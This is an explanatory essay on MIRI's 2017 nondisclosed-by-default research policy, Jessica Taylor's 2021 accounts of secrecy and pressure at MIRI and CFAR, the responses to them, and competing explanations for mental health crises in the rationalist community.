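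### The 2017 research program

In December 2017, MIRI (2017) told donors that it was exploring new research directions after its view of the strategic landscape had changed. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the research's purpose but withheld the technical details.

Developers train modern AI mostly by gradient descent, which makes huge numbers of small adjustments to a system until it performs well. This method can produce a capable system that nobody understands. Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein wanted to replace it with something as broadly useful but transparent enough for people to aim at a chosen goal. MIRI also wanted to write software to test its intuitions about alignment, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Good engineers could speed up this work, whereas MIRI's earlier research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

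Soares called the goal "deconfusion," which meant learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. At ten he had been confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 were. By twenty he wasn't, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He thought people discussing how to "aim" an AI were still as confused as he had been at ten.

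Soares warned that MIRI's new methods would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon, and that people would have to judge them mostly by abstract arguments for now. He was still confident in the work, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon." MIRI spent $1.75 million in 2016. By 2020, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), it was spending over $7.4 million, some of it on relocating staff during the pandemic.

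### "Nondisclosed-by-default"

MIRI said in April 2017 that it would keep its exploratory work private at least until late that year. In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's research was now "nondisclosed-by-default," meaning that results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares worried that MIRI's discoveries might help people build AGI before anyone could make it safe. Some discoveries carry little risk of this. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks the possible error in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the invention of programs that can recognize a cat, though it can't do so by itself. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether MIRI's discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

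This uncertainty also affected how researchers thought. Soares reported that he and others had flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered. Researchers said they could think more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats. Everyone there knew that nothing would get out without a long approval process, so they could leave worries about publishing an idea until later.

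Soares also wanted to save time. He thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them would slow the research. In 2017, however, MIRI had said that writing up results would often be worth the effort.

Short timelines strengthen this case by making speed more urgent, but Soares pointed out that MIRI's ideas would be less likely to hasten AGI if existing methods were already close to producing it. He still kept the precaution because MIRI's staff disagreed considerably about timelines, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

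He expected the policy to have significant drawbacks for MIRI, making it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback from other scientists, and show donors that the work deserved their money. He still expected it to speed up the research overall. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to the dangers of openness, in a field whose researchers routinely post papers online for free.

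### Who could see what

Little public information exists about how the policy worked from day to day. Taylor left in 2017, so Taylor's account describes its early form. Many colleagues were working on secret projects that Taylor learned almost nothing about. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since a truthful answer might reveal that someone had a secret project. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects.

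Yudkowsky recommended something similar for companies building AGI. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017, he described an adequate project as one that withholds information from any member who doesn't need it, and whose members all understand and agree with the secrecy.

Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy still published mathematical work, and Evan Hubinger joined MIRI on the understanding that his research would stay public. But MIRI cautioned in 2020 that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole. In his announcement, Soares did not say who would decide whether to release a result, or how a researcher could challenge a decision.

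### How secrecy affects belief

Suppose five researchers have separate secret projects and all five are stuck. In an ordinary laboratory, they would find this out over lunch and start to doubt the whole program. Under the rule Taylor described, each might conclude that only their own project was in trouble. Only the executive who heard from all five could see the pattern, and the researchers would have to trust that person to notice it and tell them.

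Outsiders had even less information. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (May 2019) told supporters that research had "continued apace." Donors couldn't verify this from the public papers, which weren't representative of the unpublished research, or by asking those involved, who weren't allowed to answer. They had to decide whether to trust Soares and Yudkowsky's judgment.

Secrecy about the reasons for a forecast causes a similar problem. If a respected researcher says that AGI may be ten years away but that the reasons are too dangerous to share, the listener can accept or dismiss the forecast but can't argue with the reasons. The listener may even take the secrecy as evidence that the argument is strong, although someone who sincerely believed a weak argument was dangerous would hide it too.

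Soares wrote openly that many of the people MIRI eventually persuaded had first thought its outlook weird, silly or wrong, and came around after months or years of its worldview "slowly rubbing off on them." He advised readers to start exposing themselves to that worldview if they expected to change their minds because MIRI was right, and "not because we all got tricked by false-but-compelling ideas." Few people can tell which of these has happened to them. Criticism from outsiders would have helped, but the secrecy policy gave outsiders much less to criticize.

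The loss may have been small, because few outsiders had engaged closely with MIRI's research when it was public. Soares said he kept meeting people who had read some of the papers and deeply misunderstood their purpose. Secrecy probably did more damage inside MIRI, because the colleagues who weren't allowed to ask about a project were among the few people who could have understood it.

### Classified work and Conjecture's rules

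One defense of the policy was that it helped people concentrate. Commenting on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Ben Pace compared the policy to the advice that successful founders and mathematicians give about focus, and called it "quite sensible."

Another argument was that such secrecy is ordinary in government. Someone with a security clearance may not discuss a classified project even with a teammate who doesn't need to know about it, and some employees can't admit that a project exists. If MIRI's ideas were as dangerous as it feared, its rules were fairly normal. But governments also have detailed written rules and officials who interpret them. In the United States, inspectors general and committees of Congress can investigate secret programs from outside. Nobody has described an equivalent at MIRI.

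A small organization can have some of this. Conjecture, an AI safety company, later published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI and excludes secrets that would merely embarrass the company.

| | MIRI, from public accounts | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Not stated | A named coordinator, with three named successors |
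| Who knows about a secret project | An executive and those working on it | The coordinator and the people on a written list |
| What colleagues may discuss | Researchers should not ask about one another's projects | Employees may say that they have a secret project, but nothing more |
| Where objections go | Not stated | To the coordinator, who has the final word |
| When the rules come up for review | Not stated | Every quarter, in a meeting of the whole company |

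Conjecture limited access even among employees because secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. Conjecture also acknowledged in its policy that secrecy was emotionally hard, since most employees socialized mainly with coworkers and talked a lot about work. Two staff members volunteered to listen to anyone who was struggling.

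An employee who disagrees with the coordinator has little room to appeal, but there are some checks. The coordinator has to justify refusing a request to make a new project secret, and if someone accuses him of leaking, his deputy judges the case. Before private work becomes public, everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders have to agree. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky as one of those outsiders, so even they might have come from the same small circle.

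### The research "largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI said it was making steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed," because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They felt it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others tried something else. In its 2024 retrospective, MIRI said it had kept supporting the program on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

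The secrecy didn't stop MIRI's leaders from noticing that the research had failed, which counts in its favor. Two years after saying that nobody expected the research to end soon, they gave up on it and told their donors. Organizations that publish everything often take longer to abandon a favorite idea. MIRI partly credited the pandemic. Many researchers had moved into shared houses in the countryside, where they found that they tested ideas and changed course faster. Ambitious research usually fails, and publishing would not have rescued a bad theory.

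The failure is only weak evidence against Soares's prediction that the policy would speed up research, because nobody ran the same program in the open for comparison. An outsider might have spotted a fatal flaw in 2018 and saved MIRI two years. The ideas may also have been less dangerous than MIRI feared, since they did not lead to the new foundations it was looking for.

The failure was also harder to learn from. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the theory was flawed, or the problem was too hard. The 2020 announcement described what the project had attempted but gave no results that would let readers form an opinion.

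The cause of the failure matters for judging how hard alignment is. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% estimate that alignment is extremely hard, in which case any such project would fail. If the project was run so badly that it had an 80% chance of failing even on a manageable problem, its failure should raise that estimate only to 56%. If it was run well enough that this chance was only 20%, the estimate should rise to 83%.

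MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about nearly everyone else's proposals, and over the next year they became much blunter about it. Their own failed project had added to their experience of how hard alignment is, but an outsider deciding between 56% and 83% had little evidence besides their word.

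## 2021: former members describe pressure and secrecy

On October 13, 2021, Zoe Curzi published an essay about her time at Leverage Research, a separate Bay Area organization that studied psychology and hoped to save the world. She described trainers doing deep psychological work on people they also lived with or made funding decisions about. Members debugged people below them in the hierarchy but never those above. She wrote that a supervisor had confided to her that Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, might be the greatest philosopher ever. People who left unofficially agreed not to speak badly of Leverage. Curzi wrote that it took her years to trust her own judgment again.

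Aella, a writer who had lived with Curzi in the months before the essay appeared, commented that well-established rationalist groups had good norms for preventing such things. Jessica Taylor thought this was plainly false. Later that month she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, arguing that most of what people objected to at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR at about the same time.

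Taylor had turned down Google to become a MIRI researcher in 2015. She had already worked out several ideas in the Sequences on her own. She knew that some people called MIRI a cult, but thought this didn't matter much as long as the ideas were reasonable. She did some of her best research there before leaving in June 2017. In December 2021 she wrote a longer follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, partly to answer a comment by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander about the causes of her later breakdown. She added corrections to both posts as people replied.

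The most important reply came from Soares, her former boss. He said he was sad about her experience and believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. But he recognized some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood or misconstrued him, and he said they had regularly miscommunicated before she left. He was wary of criticizing a former employee in public, because it might discourage others from speaking, and he didn't plan to argue at length. Taylor thanked him, said his reply had made her feel better, and linked to it from her post.

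### Secrecy between colleagues

Taylor's best-known complaint is that a rule barred researchers from asking one another about their projects. In *Occupational Infohazards*, she wrote that they were supposed to talk to an executive, Soares, instead. A friend told her that cults use the same tactic to keep their victims from talking to each other.

Taylor objected that MIRI asked a lot of its staff and donors because it claimed its work was extraordinarily important, but withheld the information they needed to judge that claim. MIRI said the information was dangerous, but staff and donors couldn't judge that either. Taylor concluded that MIRI's leaders were in effect asking people to submit to their personal authority.

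Soares did not dispute the rule in his reply. One critic of Taylor's post saw the rule as an attempt to compartmentalize some information, and thought an outsider hostile to MIRI had been presenting this as sinister. Many companies do the same with trade secrets. But Taylor's argument holds even if the leaders were sincere.

Taylor also wrote that Soares had complained that Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI who had become a critic of it, was distracting "his" employees from their work. She called discouraging such contact a common cult tactic. Soares said he had been talking about someone else, and Taylor added in a correction that she no longer remembered who had told her it was Vassar. Another critic pointed out that asking an outsider to stop distracting people is very different from stopping colleagues from talking to each other.

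### Timelines and an unpublished forecast

Taylor doubted that AGI would arrive soon. She wrote that people made "quite a lot of effort" to convince her both that it would and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. Someone in the community told her that if she disagreed about timelines, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality," roughly the skill of judging how to reason. In a correction, she said Yudkowsky himself would aggressively reject this way of settling the question.

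After that correction, the remark is evidence about one unnamed person and very weak evidence about MIRI's leaders. It is still a bad argument, because it would work equally well against any disagreement with Yudkowsky. Someone who accepts it no longer has an independent impression of when AGI will arrive.

Trying to change her mind was not improper in itself, since people who think AGI could be ten years away will naturally argue with a colleague who doesn't. In April 2017, while Taylor was still there, MIRI reported that its researchers had reached no consensus on timelines. Doubters could evidently keep their jobs, though the report doesn't show how comfortable they were.

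Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when people would develop AI. By her account, others discouraged her, saying that a real conversation about this among rationalists would make AI come sooner. She later published similar forecasts elsewhere and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous they were. Soares did not address this claim, but the commenter who had compared the community to a running herd in 2019 reported hearing much the same advice from people at several organizations, which gives Taylor's account some support.

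Such a rule keeps both short and long forecasts off the internet, but it would do more to limit the reach of a researcher with a longer forecast and less status. People at MIRI could still hear what Soares and Yudkowsky thought by talking to them, while that researcher would have a smaller audience.

Taylor had firmer evidence that MIRI's public statements could differ from its leaders' private views. In 2017 she told Soares that a statement on MIRI's blog was misleading. By her account, he insisted that it wasn't a lie, because "excited" could describe the strength of a feeling without meaning it was positive. In late 2021 he acknowledged having posted "political banalities" on the blog while she worked there. A critic who disputed much of Taylor's December post said they had learned from it that Soares had retracted a statement about OpenAI. Although being polite about another organization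 is very different from hiding a belief about extinction, this does show that readers could not always take MIRI's official enthusiasm at face value.

### "Downvote Eliezer in his head"

In 2017 Taylor was talking with Vassar, who liked to discuss how well people reasoned, including the leaders of MIRI and CFAR. She recalled Salamon saying that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head." Salamon supposedly thought this was bad because people who no longer agreed on a leader would lose motivation to act.

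If Taylor remembered this correctly, one of the most influential people in the community was treating a lower opinion of Yudkowsky as a problem for the group, whether or not he deserved it. Salamon told her years later that she had been worried about bias, because Vassar was encouraging downvotes but not upvotes. Taylor included this in the post but said it wasn't her impression at the time.

Salamon's version is more defensible, because hearing only criticism of someone leaves a person with too low an opinion of him. But hearing only praise would distort that opinion too, and several people at Taylor's workplace told her that humanity would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. Neither version suggests that anyone ordered the unnamed colleague to admire Yudkowsky.

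In the thread under Soares's reply, a commenter described how pressure can arise without such an order. The commenter imagined a libertarian group whose leader tweets that anyone who understood taxation would never stop screaming. If an honest economist hired by the group noticed data suggesting that taxes are sometimes good for the economy, the economist might wonder whether the boss would scream, and drop the subject. The commenter was thinking of a similar tweet by Yudkowsky about neural networks, and thought MIRI couldn't decide whether it was an advocacy group or a research group. Another person answered that MIRI was nowhere near being an advocacy group, since it had said basically nothing in public for four years. A third thought the tweet was obviously a joke.

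### The request for an AGI design

In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor wrote that Soares told her the pieces needed to make AGI probably already existed and only had to be put together. He wouldn't explain how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out and said she could. Taylor, who had a master's degree from Stanford in computer science and AI, considered this completely ridiculous. She compared it to a machine learning class in which the final project is to design a working AGI without any hints. She came to believe that MIRI was asking her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge as a condition of joining an inner circle.

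Several readers thought Soares had wanted something much more ordinary, an AGI design that wouldn't work but could show researchers what they didn't understand. Taylor answered that such a design could not have supported what Soares had told her, because the history of AI is full of designs that don't work.

Soares replied that he hadn't meant to suggest the pieces were very likely available, and that he hadn't expected either Taylor or himself to produce a workable design. Taylor still thought her interpretation had been reasonable, given what a listener would normally infer from such a remark. But she softened her summary, which had originally said that MIRI claimed to know about a working design. After a critic pointed out that this was much stronger than the conversation she described, she changed it to say that Soares's words had implied this.

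This looks like a misunderstanding between two people who both remember it honestly. A confused employee would ordinarily ask a coworker what the boss had meant, but Taylor's colleagues weren't supposed to discuss their projects with her, so she had few chances to find out that she might have misread him.

### A few people who had to save the world

Taylor recognized what Curzi had called "rarity narratives," the belief that a group is exceptionally important. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she described MIRI's task as creating a complete theory of values, decisions and reasoning, and using it to build a safe AI before the rest of the world built AGI. She wrote that leaders thought they probably had less than 20 years, and that they expected to be faster partly because they were "actually trying" and other people weren't.

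Taylor gradually took on more of the responsibility for solving alignment. She noticed where other people fell short, decided that she had special skills, and concluded that the job was uniquely hers. She asked a CFAR instructor whether the plan was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. She later added Salamon's clarification that this was some people's plan, but that people usually accepted others who didn't want to change themselves.

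Soares objected to Taylor's description of the plan itself. She had written that he often talked about needing a plan to make the whole future go well. In her example, a limited AI would design nanotechnology, people would use the nanotechnology to create a digital copy of a human mind, and a small group including that copy would take over the world. Soares said this was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he had no great confidence in it, and that he wanted every team working on AGI to think through such plans. He thought she might have heard "we" as MIRI when he meant humanity. Taylor corrected the post to say that the small group didn't have to be MIRI and that the plan was an example.

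Taylor and Soares also disagreed about a conversation on DeepMind. Taylor had suggested persuading its researchers to care about alignment. She recalled Soares and Yudkowsky calling this naive and saying that DeepMind wouldn't stop dangerous research even if given good reasons, so it made sense for MIRI to compete by developing precursors to AGI itself. Soares said he had meant that persuasion might take too long even if it was possible. Taylor remembered him calling it intractable, and pointed out that many people can read the same written argument at once. If Taylor is right, MIRI's leaders had little reason to expect useful disagreement from the people who knew the most about building AI.

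Sabien, too, said the sense of rarity had existed at CFAR, and that it bothered him. He remembered arguing with a colleague who thought Bay Area rationalists held a surprisingly large share of the world's ability to get things done, perhaps 1%, perhaps 10%. Salamon agreed there was some truth in the charge, and said the attitude had come mostly through her. Asterisk later traced some of the attitude to the Sequences, arguing that they implicitly promise readers a place in a small elite that will shape humanity's future.

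Taylor thought that feeling special was sometimes justified. The early quantum physicists were a small group who changed history, and she considered her own work rare and important. But she worried that a group that feels special can stop learning from anyone else, and that its members may attempt things far beyond their abilities, or pretend to.

### PhoenixFriend and the CFAR staff

Most of Taylor's testimony is about MIRI. The harshest account of CFAR came from PhoenixFriend, a pseudonymous commenter on her October post who described working there. PhoenixFriend wrote that junior staff could hardly avoid being debugged by Salamon and other leaders, who could easily avoid it themselves. Leaders were considered entitled to refuse to double crux, but junior employees who refused looked intellectually dishonest. Staff were under a lot of pressure to defer to Salamon if she knew everything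 they knew and still disagreed. When she came to expect AGI sooner, many employees and volunteers supposedly adopted her view almost overnight.

Sabien, who worked full-time at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018, replied to these points one by one. He said he remembered fewer than five debugging sessions with junior colleagues and had never been the one pushing for them. He denied that leaders manipulated people by casting them as characters in stories. But he found the complaint about double crux believable, and he said he had boycotted the staff's Circling sessions for several months until he heard that attending was part of the job. He said he hadn't seen anyone adopt Salamon's timelines overnight, but could neither confirm nor deny that it happened.

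Eli Tyre, who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020, said the account did not resemble his experience at all and that several points seemed flatly false. He thought it was misleading to describe some staff as "rank-and-file" because CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 staff, and they took turns leading projects. He said he could end a conversation with Salamon whenever he liked, and estimated that they had a deep one about every four months. But he admitted that early on he had been too willing to defer to her, and might change direction at her suggestion without really understanding why he should.

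Salamon conceded more than either of them. She could think of at least three people at CFAR who had been more or less forced into a lot of debugging, in ways she now thought were clearly wrong. She guessed that most of the others had not been. She also agreed that people had felt pressure to defer to her, and thought she had probably caused it. She would keep her own opinion vague, listen closely to the other person's, and bring up evidence against one assumption after another until the person deferred to her. She admitted that part of her had wanted this.

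Double crux requires both people to lay out their reasons. In the conversations Salamon described, only one person did, so only that person's reasons could be shown to be wrong. Someone could leave such a conversation believing they had thought the matter through. Salamon's account is the best evidence in the exchange for socialization at CFAR, because she was describing her own method. It doesn't show what people came to believe as a result, and PhoenixFriend's claim about timelines remains unconfirmed.

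The denials are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose 20 people worked at CFAR over the years and leaders pressured three of them. Two former employees picked at random would have a 72% chance of both being among the other 17, and both could honestly say they had never seen the problem. One commenter added that people who misbehave often hide it from colleagues who would object. Sabien replied that this had happened to him with someone else in the community, whose worst behavior he never saw.

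### Was the comparison with Leverage fair?

Many people who accepted some of Taylor's criticisms disliked her comparison with Leverage. Aella thought it cheapened what Curzi had gone through and missed what had made Leverage so damaging. She also disliked how Taylor made some of her points. For example, a Leverage supervisor had called Anders better than Kant. Taylor didn't remember anyone saying this about Yudkowsky, but guessed that many people at MIRI would have agreed with it. Aella felt this left readers with an impression the evidence didn't support, though she admitted her reading might be uncharitable.

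The timing of Taylor's post also bothered people. The post soon had more than three times as many comments as Curzi's, and a couple of people told Salamon they had been planning to write about Leverage but got distracted. One commenter, who had done some work for both MIRI and CFAR and had friends at Leverage, was very confident that Leverage had done more widespread harm, and harm of a different kind.

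Taylor acknowledged that MIRI differed from Leverage in several ways. It put less time pressure on people, and nobody asked her to sign an agreement when she left. She wrote that she wasn't sad she had chosen MIRI over Google or academia, because she had no reason to think either would have been better for her overall. She argued that ordinary companies and universities damage people too, which makes her comparison with Leverage less accusatory than it first appears.

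Salamon initially commented that Taylor's post spoke for her. Two of her colleagues were frustrated because she had agreed with one of them in private that Leverage was much worse. They pointed out that, as far as they knew, the leaders of MIRI and CFAR had never slept with subordinates, and that CFAR's staff criticized CFAR more often than they praised it. Salamon accepted both points. She guessed that a typical American would be at least ten times as horrified by the life of a randomly chosen member of Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 as by that of a staff member at MIRI or CFAR. But she thought that CFAR, like the average workplace, had done more than a tenth as much damage as Leverage to most employees' basic human capacities. One commenter called this claim extreme and unsupported.

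One of those colleagues first called Leverage "an order of magnitude worse," then changed this to "substantially worse" because the number sounded more rigorous than it was. The colleague also thought MIRI might have matched Leverage in overall intensity, since MIRI expected AGI soon, which made its story more urgent. This concession is significant because urgency matters most for beliefs about AI, and because it came from someone who thought the comparison was misleading.

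### How much are these accounts worth?

Taylor is our only source for most of the conversations at MIRI. She wrote more than four years later about a period that ended shortly before what she called a psychotic break. Her willingness to publish corrections makes her more credible. But several of those corrections say that she had inferred something she originally attributed to a leader, and her broadest claims depend on those inferences.

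The people who answered her had reputations to protect, and some still worked for the organizations. Salamon openly said this affected her reply to PhoenixFriend. She first wrote a more welcoming version, but a colleague told her it would make CFAR look worse than it was and unfairly hurt other people whose names were attached to it. She added more disagreement, but worried that this would discourage the next critic. She also offered to give the email addresses of past and present staff to anyone trustworthy who would run an anonymous survey.

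Sabien said in 2021 that he felt free to speak but was choosing to keep many of his thoughts to himself. By 2025 he was warning friends away from CFAR's workshops. His earlier denials were presumably sincere, but they left out some of what he thought about CFAR.

Taylor also suggested that MIRI had selected for people like her, writing that it probably wouldn't have hired her if she had been the type to trust her own judgment over an organization's. Her own history gives some reason to doubt this, since she disagreed about timelines and took her concerns about the blog to her boss. Kmett, who set his own terms, is another counterexample. But an employee who disagrees openly about a forecast may still find it very hard to doubt the people in charge.

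| Subject | What both sides accept | What they dispute | What nobody outside can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | MIRI limited what researchers could tell one another | Whether this was ordinary caution or a way to control people | Whether the projects were dangerous |
| Timelines | MIRI's leaders expected AGI sooner than Taylor did | How far persuasion became pressure | How many colleagues privately agreed with Taylor |
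| "Downvote Eliezer" | Salamon was concerned about Vassar's influence | Whether she feared disunity or one-sided criticism | What she said at the time |
| AGI design | Soares and Taylor discussed her attempting one | Whether he implied that a working design was within reach | The exact conversation |
| Saving the world | Some people saw the group's work as rare and vital | How exclusively MIRI's leaders relied on MIRI | How this affected each researcher's judgment |
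| Debugging at CFAR | Some staff had little real choice | How common and harmful it was | What happened in private sessions |
| Leverage | The organizations had some features in common | Whether the comparison was fair | How the harm to typical members compares |

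## 2021–2026: competing explanations for the mental health crises

In her October 2021 post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor wrote that she had a psychotic break in October 2017, about four months after leaving MIRI. She had taken psychedelics while trying to fix several deep problems in her mind at once, a plan she later called overly ambitious. While psychotic, she believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed significant parts of the world. She spent one or two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house, then was severely depressed for months.

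Taylor knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had worked with it more briefly. She also mentioned suicides in the wider community. She noted that most people around the two organizations had no breakdown, and that it was hard to hold the organizations responsible when some of those involved had not worked for them.

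Taylor blamed these illnesses on secrecy and a sense of enormous responsibility. Both could also have shaped the beliefs of colleagues who stayed well, though we can't tell from the illnesses whether MIRI is right about AI.

People have proposed at least five explanations, and we would expect a different pattern of illness from each.

| Explanation | Who would be most likely to fall ill |
|---|---|
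| Secrecy and a sense of cosmic responsibility at work | MIRI researchers, whoever their friends were |
| Michael Vassar's circle and psychedelic drugs | People close to Vassar or using psychedelics, wherever they worked |
| Prior vulnerability | People with a personal or family history of illness, some of them before they arrived |
| Work, housing and friendship in one group | People with few ties outside the community, whatever their job |
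| Ordinary rates of illness | About as many people as in any similar group of young adults |

### Secrecy and responsibility at work

Taylor made her fullest case against the workplace in *Occupational Infohazards*. She was supposed to think about AI strategy, including unlikely futures where an AI causes enormous suffering. She concluded that it might be important to imagine herself as the person who could build such an AI, so that she could avoid doing it. When a critic asked, she acknowledged that nobody had specifically suggested she do this.

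She thought the frightening ideas did less damage than being unable to talk about them, which she compared to the stress of being a spy. Secrecy also made her doubt her own motives. It makes more sense to withhold information from people who might misuse it, so she began to wonder whether she was one of them.

Soares remembered this differently. In the comments on *Occupational Infohazards*, he wrote that he had rarely mentioned such futures, mostly when someone else brought them up, and that he recommended against thinking about them in detail. He believed that people working on AI had an extreme ability to affect the future, but he didn't think MIRI's researchers were likely to cause astronomical harm. He said he had noticed the pressure on Taylor and tried to counteract it, and added, "Clearly, I failed at this."

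Taylor's former boss had since learned that blunt talk of large disasters might trigger psychotic episodes in people predisposed to them, and he considered this a compelling reason to use milder language. This supports part of Taylor's explanation, because he accepted that the way people talked at MIRI could be dangerous, but the danger he described was to people who were already vulnerable.

The resemblance between Taylor's delusions and her job is weaker evidence. A person who becomes psychotic may build delusions out of whatever they have been thinking about, even if those thoughts didn't make them ill. A MIRI employee who had not overlapped with Taylor made a similar point about secrecy, suggesting that it might have entered her psychosis simply because it was happening around her.

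Illness among employees in other social circles would be better evidence. Taylor had heard of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic between 2017 and 2021 without talking much to Vassar. She didn't say what they had worked on, so we can't tell whether secrecy affected them.

### Vassar's circle and psychedelic drugs

Alexander gave a different explanation in the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. He wrote that Taylor had belonged to a group around Vassar whose members thought ordinary society was so corrupt and traumatizing that people had to "jailbreak" themselves from it. He said this involved tough conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelics. He thought the combination of drugs and paranoia had made several people psychotic. He also thought most or all of the people Taylor described had been involved with Vassar's circle or with a splinter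 group known as the Zizians. He said he lacked hard evidence for all of this and didn't think Vassar did it on purpose.

Alexander then talked to Vassar, who denied it. In an update, Alexander wrote that they agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, in a part of the community that included some people Vassar had influenced. Vassar might not have been a central member of that group. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people spread, and Vassar still disagreed.

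Taylor said she had tried psychedelics before talking much with Vassar, and that he was a minor influence among many. Alexander had claimed that Vassar's circle discouraged people from seeking treatment. Taylor answered that friends had cared for her at home for about a week and then decided to send her to a hospital. She believed Vassar had taken part in the decision, but wasn't sure. She wrote that a medication Vassar suggested for her sleep had made her psychosis worse, though she thought it had been a reasonable guess. One critic pointed out that this detail counted against him in a post that largely defended him.

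Two other people who had been psychotic and knew Vassar also wrote that he wasn't the main cause. One blamed their own casual drug use, which they said Vassar had "chided" them for. A third said Vassar had been central to their delusions, but was only one part of a much larger story, and that they had rarely spoken to him.

In December, Alexander commented on *Occupational Infohazards* that he generally agreed with Taylor's facts about Vassar, though he disagreed with many of her interpretations and knew nothing about the climate at MIRI. He was much more cautious than in his original comment, and now thought that Vassar's ideas and psychedelics were "not the single unique cause" of her problems but may have contributed.

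Even if many of the people who fell ill knew Vassar, he may not have made them ill. One commenter suggested that he attracted people who were already prone to psychosis and critical of MIRI. Another had seen him help in a fair number of crises that ended well and that nobody heard about. A person who often helps friends in trouble will know an unusual number of people who have breakdowns, even if he caused none of them.

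Taylor also thought Alexander's first explanation was inconsistent. People had mocked Leverage for believing that its members could implant harmful ideas in each other's minds, but now some of them believed that Vassar could cause psychosis by talking, even through intermediaries. Alexander admitted that this was "very awkward," but answered that everyone who believes in cults already accepts that people can sometimes have an unhealthy influence on each other. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how strong Vassar's influence was.

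### How readers voted

By Taylor's figures, her October post had a score above +200 before Alexander commented. When she published *Occupational Infohazards* in December, the October post had fallen to +61, while his comment stood at +382. Yudkowsky and others thought the October post was misleading because it left out Vassar.

Readers had some good reasons to change their votes, since Taylor had mentioned Vassar only as a collaborator and other people had criticized the post on different grounds. But many seem to have preferred an explanation that its author said he couldn't fully support, perhaps because he was a psychiatrist and a popular writer. A former employee thinking of publishing a similar account could have learned from those scores that they might lose much of their support if a respected person offered a diagnosis. LessWrong's staff thought threads like this one went badly under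 the existing voting system. On Taylor's December post, with her permission, they tested separate votes for whether people liked a comment and whether they agreed with it.

### Prior vulnerability

Taylor had a family history of bipolar disorder and described herself as scrupulous, as many effective altruists are. But she had also thought of herself as fairly resilient. In the comments on *Occupational Infohazards*, someone asked what share of intellectually curious graduate students would suffer this way in the same environment. She guessed 30%, though she said it was hard to know how badly they would suffer. If that is right, many more people at MIRI should have been in distress than anyone has reported, most of them with problems milder than psychosis.

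Soares reportedly put more emphasis on how people respond to ideas. According to *Nate Soares' Life Advice*, a good number of people in his social circle had gone insane after treating facts about the world as "invitations" to do so. One such fact was an abstruse theoretical claim about ideal prediction. Plenty of people can read such a claim and remain well, so the outcome must depend partly on the person or their circumstances. But advice to decline the invitation assumes that people can choose, and someone in the early stages of psychosis may not be able to.

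Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people connected with its cultlike groups for a 2025 Asterisk article about them. Brennan found that many members were mentally ill, traumatized, unemployed or barely able to pay rent when they joined. Brennan thinks the Sequences appeal especially to people with serious problems because they seem to promise a way of thinking that will solve those problems.

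Brennan didn't think this was enough to explain what went wrong. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he entered the community and joined Benton House, an early group house meant to recruit talented young rationalists. He told Brennan that he would get out of bed and learn to program because the future of the universe depended on it. This is close to the sense of responsibility Taylor blamed, but Blume learned useful skills and became less depressed. Brennan credited the people around him, who helped him put his idealism to practical use.

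### Work, housing and friendship in one group

Many people in the community, including Taylor, socialized mostly within it. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she wrote that there was relatively little separation between work and the rest of life, and that she and others had grown distant from old friends and family who didn't understand the importance of their work. When someone in this situation starts to behave strangely, fewer outsiders are around to notice.

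In March 2023, Bloomberg included Qiaochu Yuan's story in an article mostly about the treatment of women in the community. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg News*, an EA Forum post, quotes the article at length. Yuan said he began spending time with rationalists in 2013, when he was a doctoral student in mathematics. After he started to take seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, he dropped out, stopped thinking about retirement, and drifted away from friends who weren't devoted to preventing catastrophe.

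Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism who had become disillusioned with effective altruism, described a subtler pressure within the movement. She told Bloomberg that when high-status people said AI risk was vital, others deferred to them, and people who didn't understand worried that they weren't smart enough. This kind of pressure could lead people to agree even if it made no one ill.

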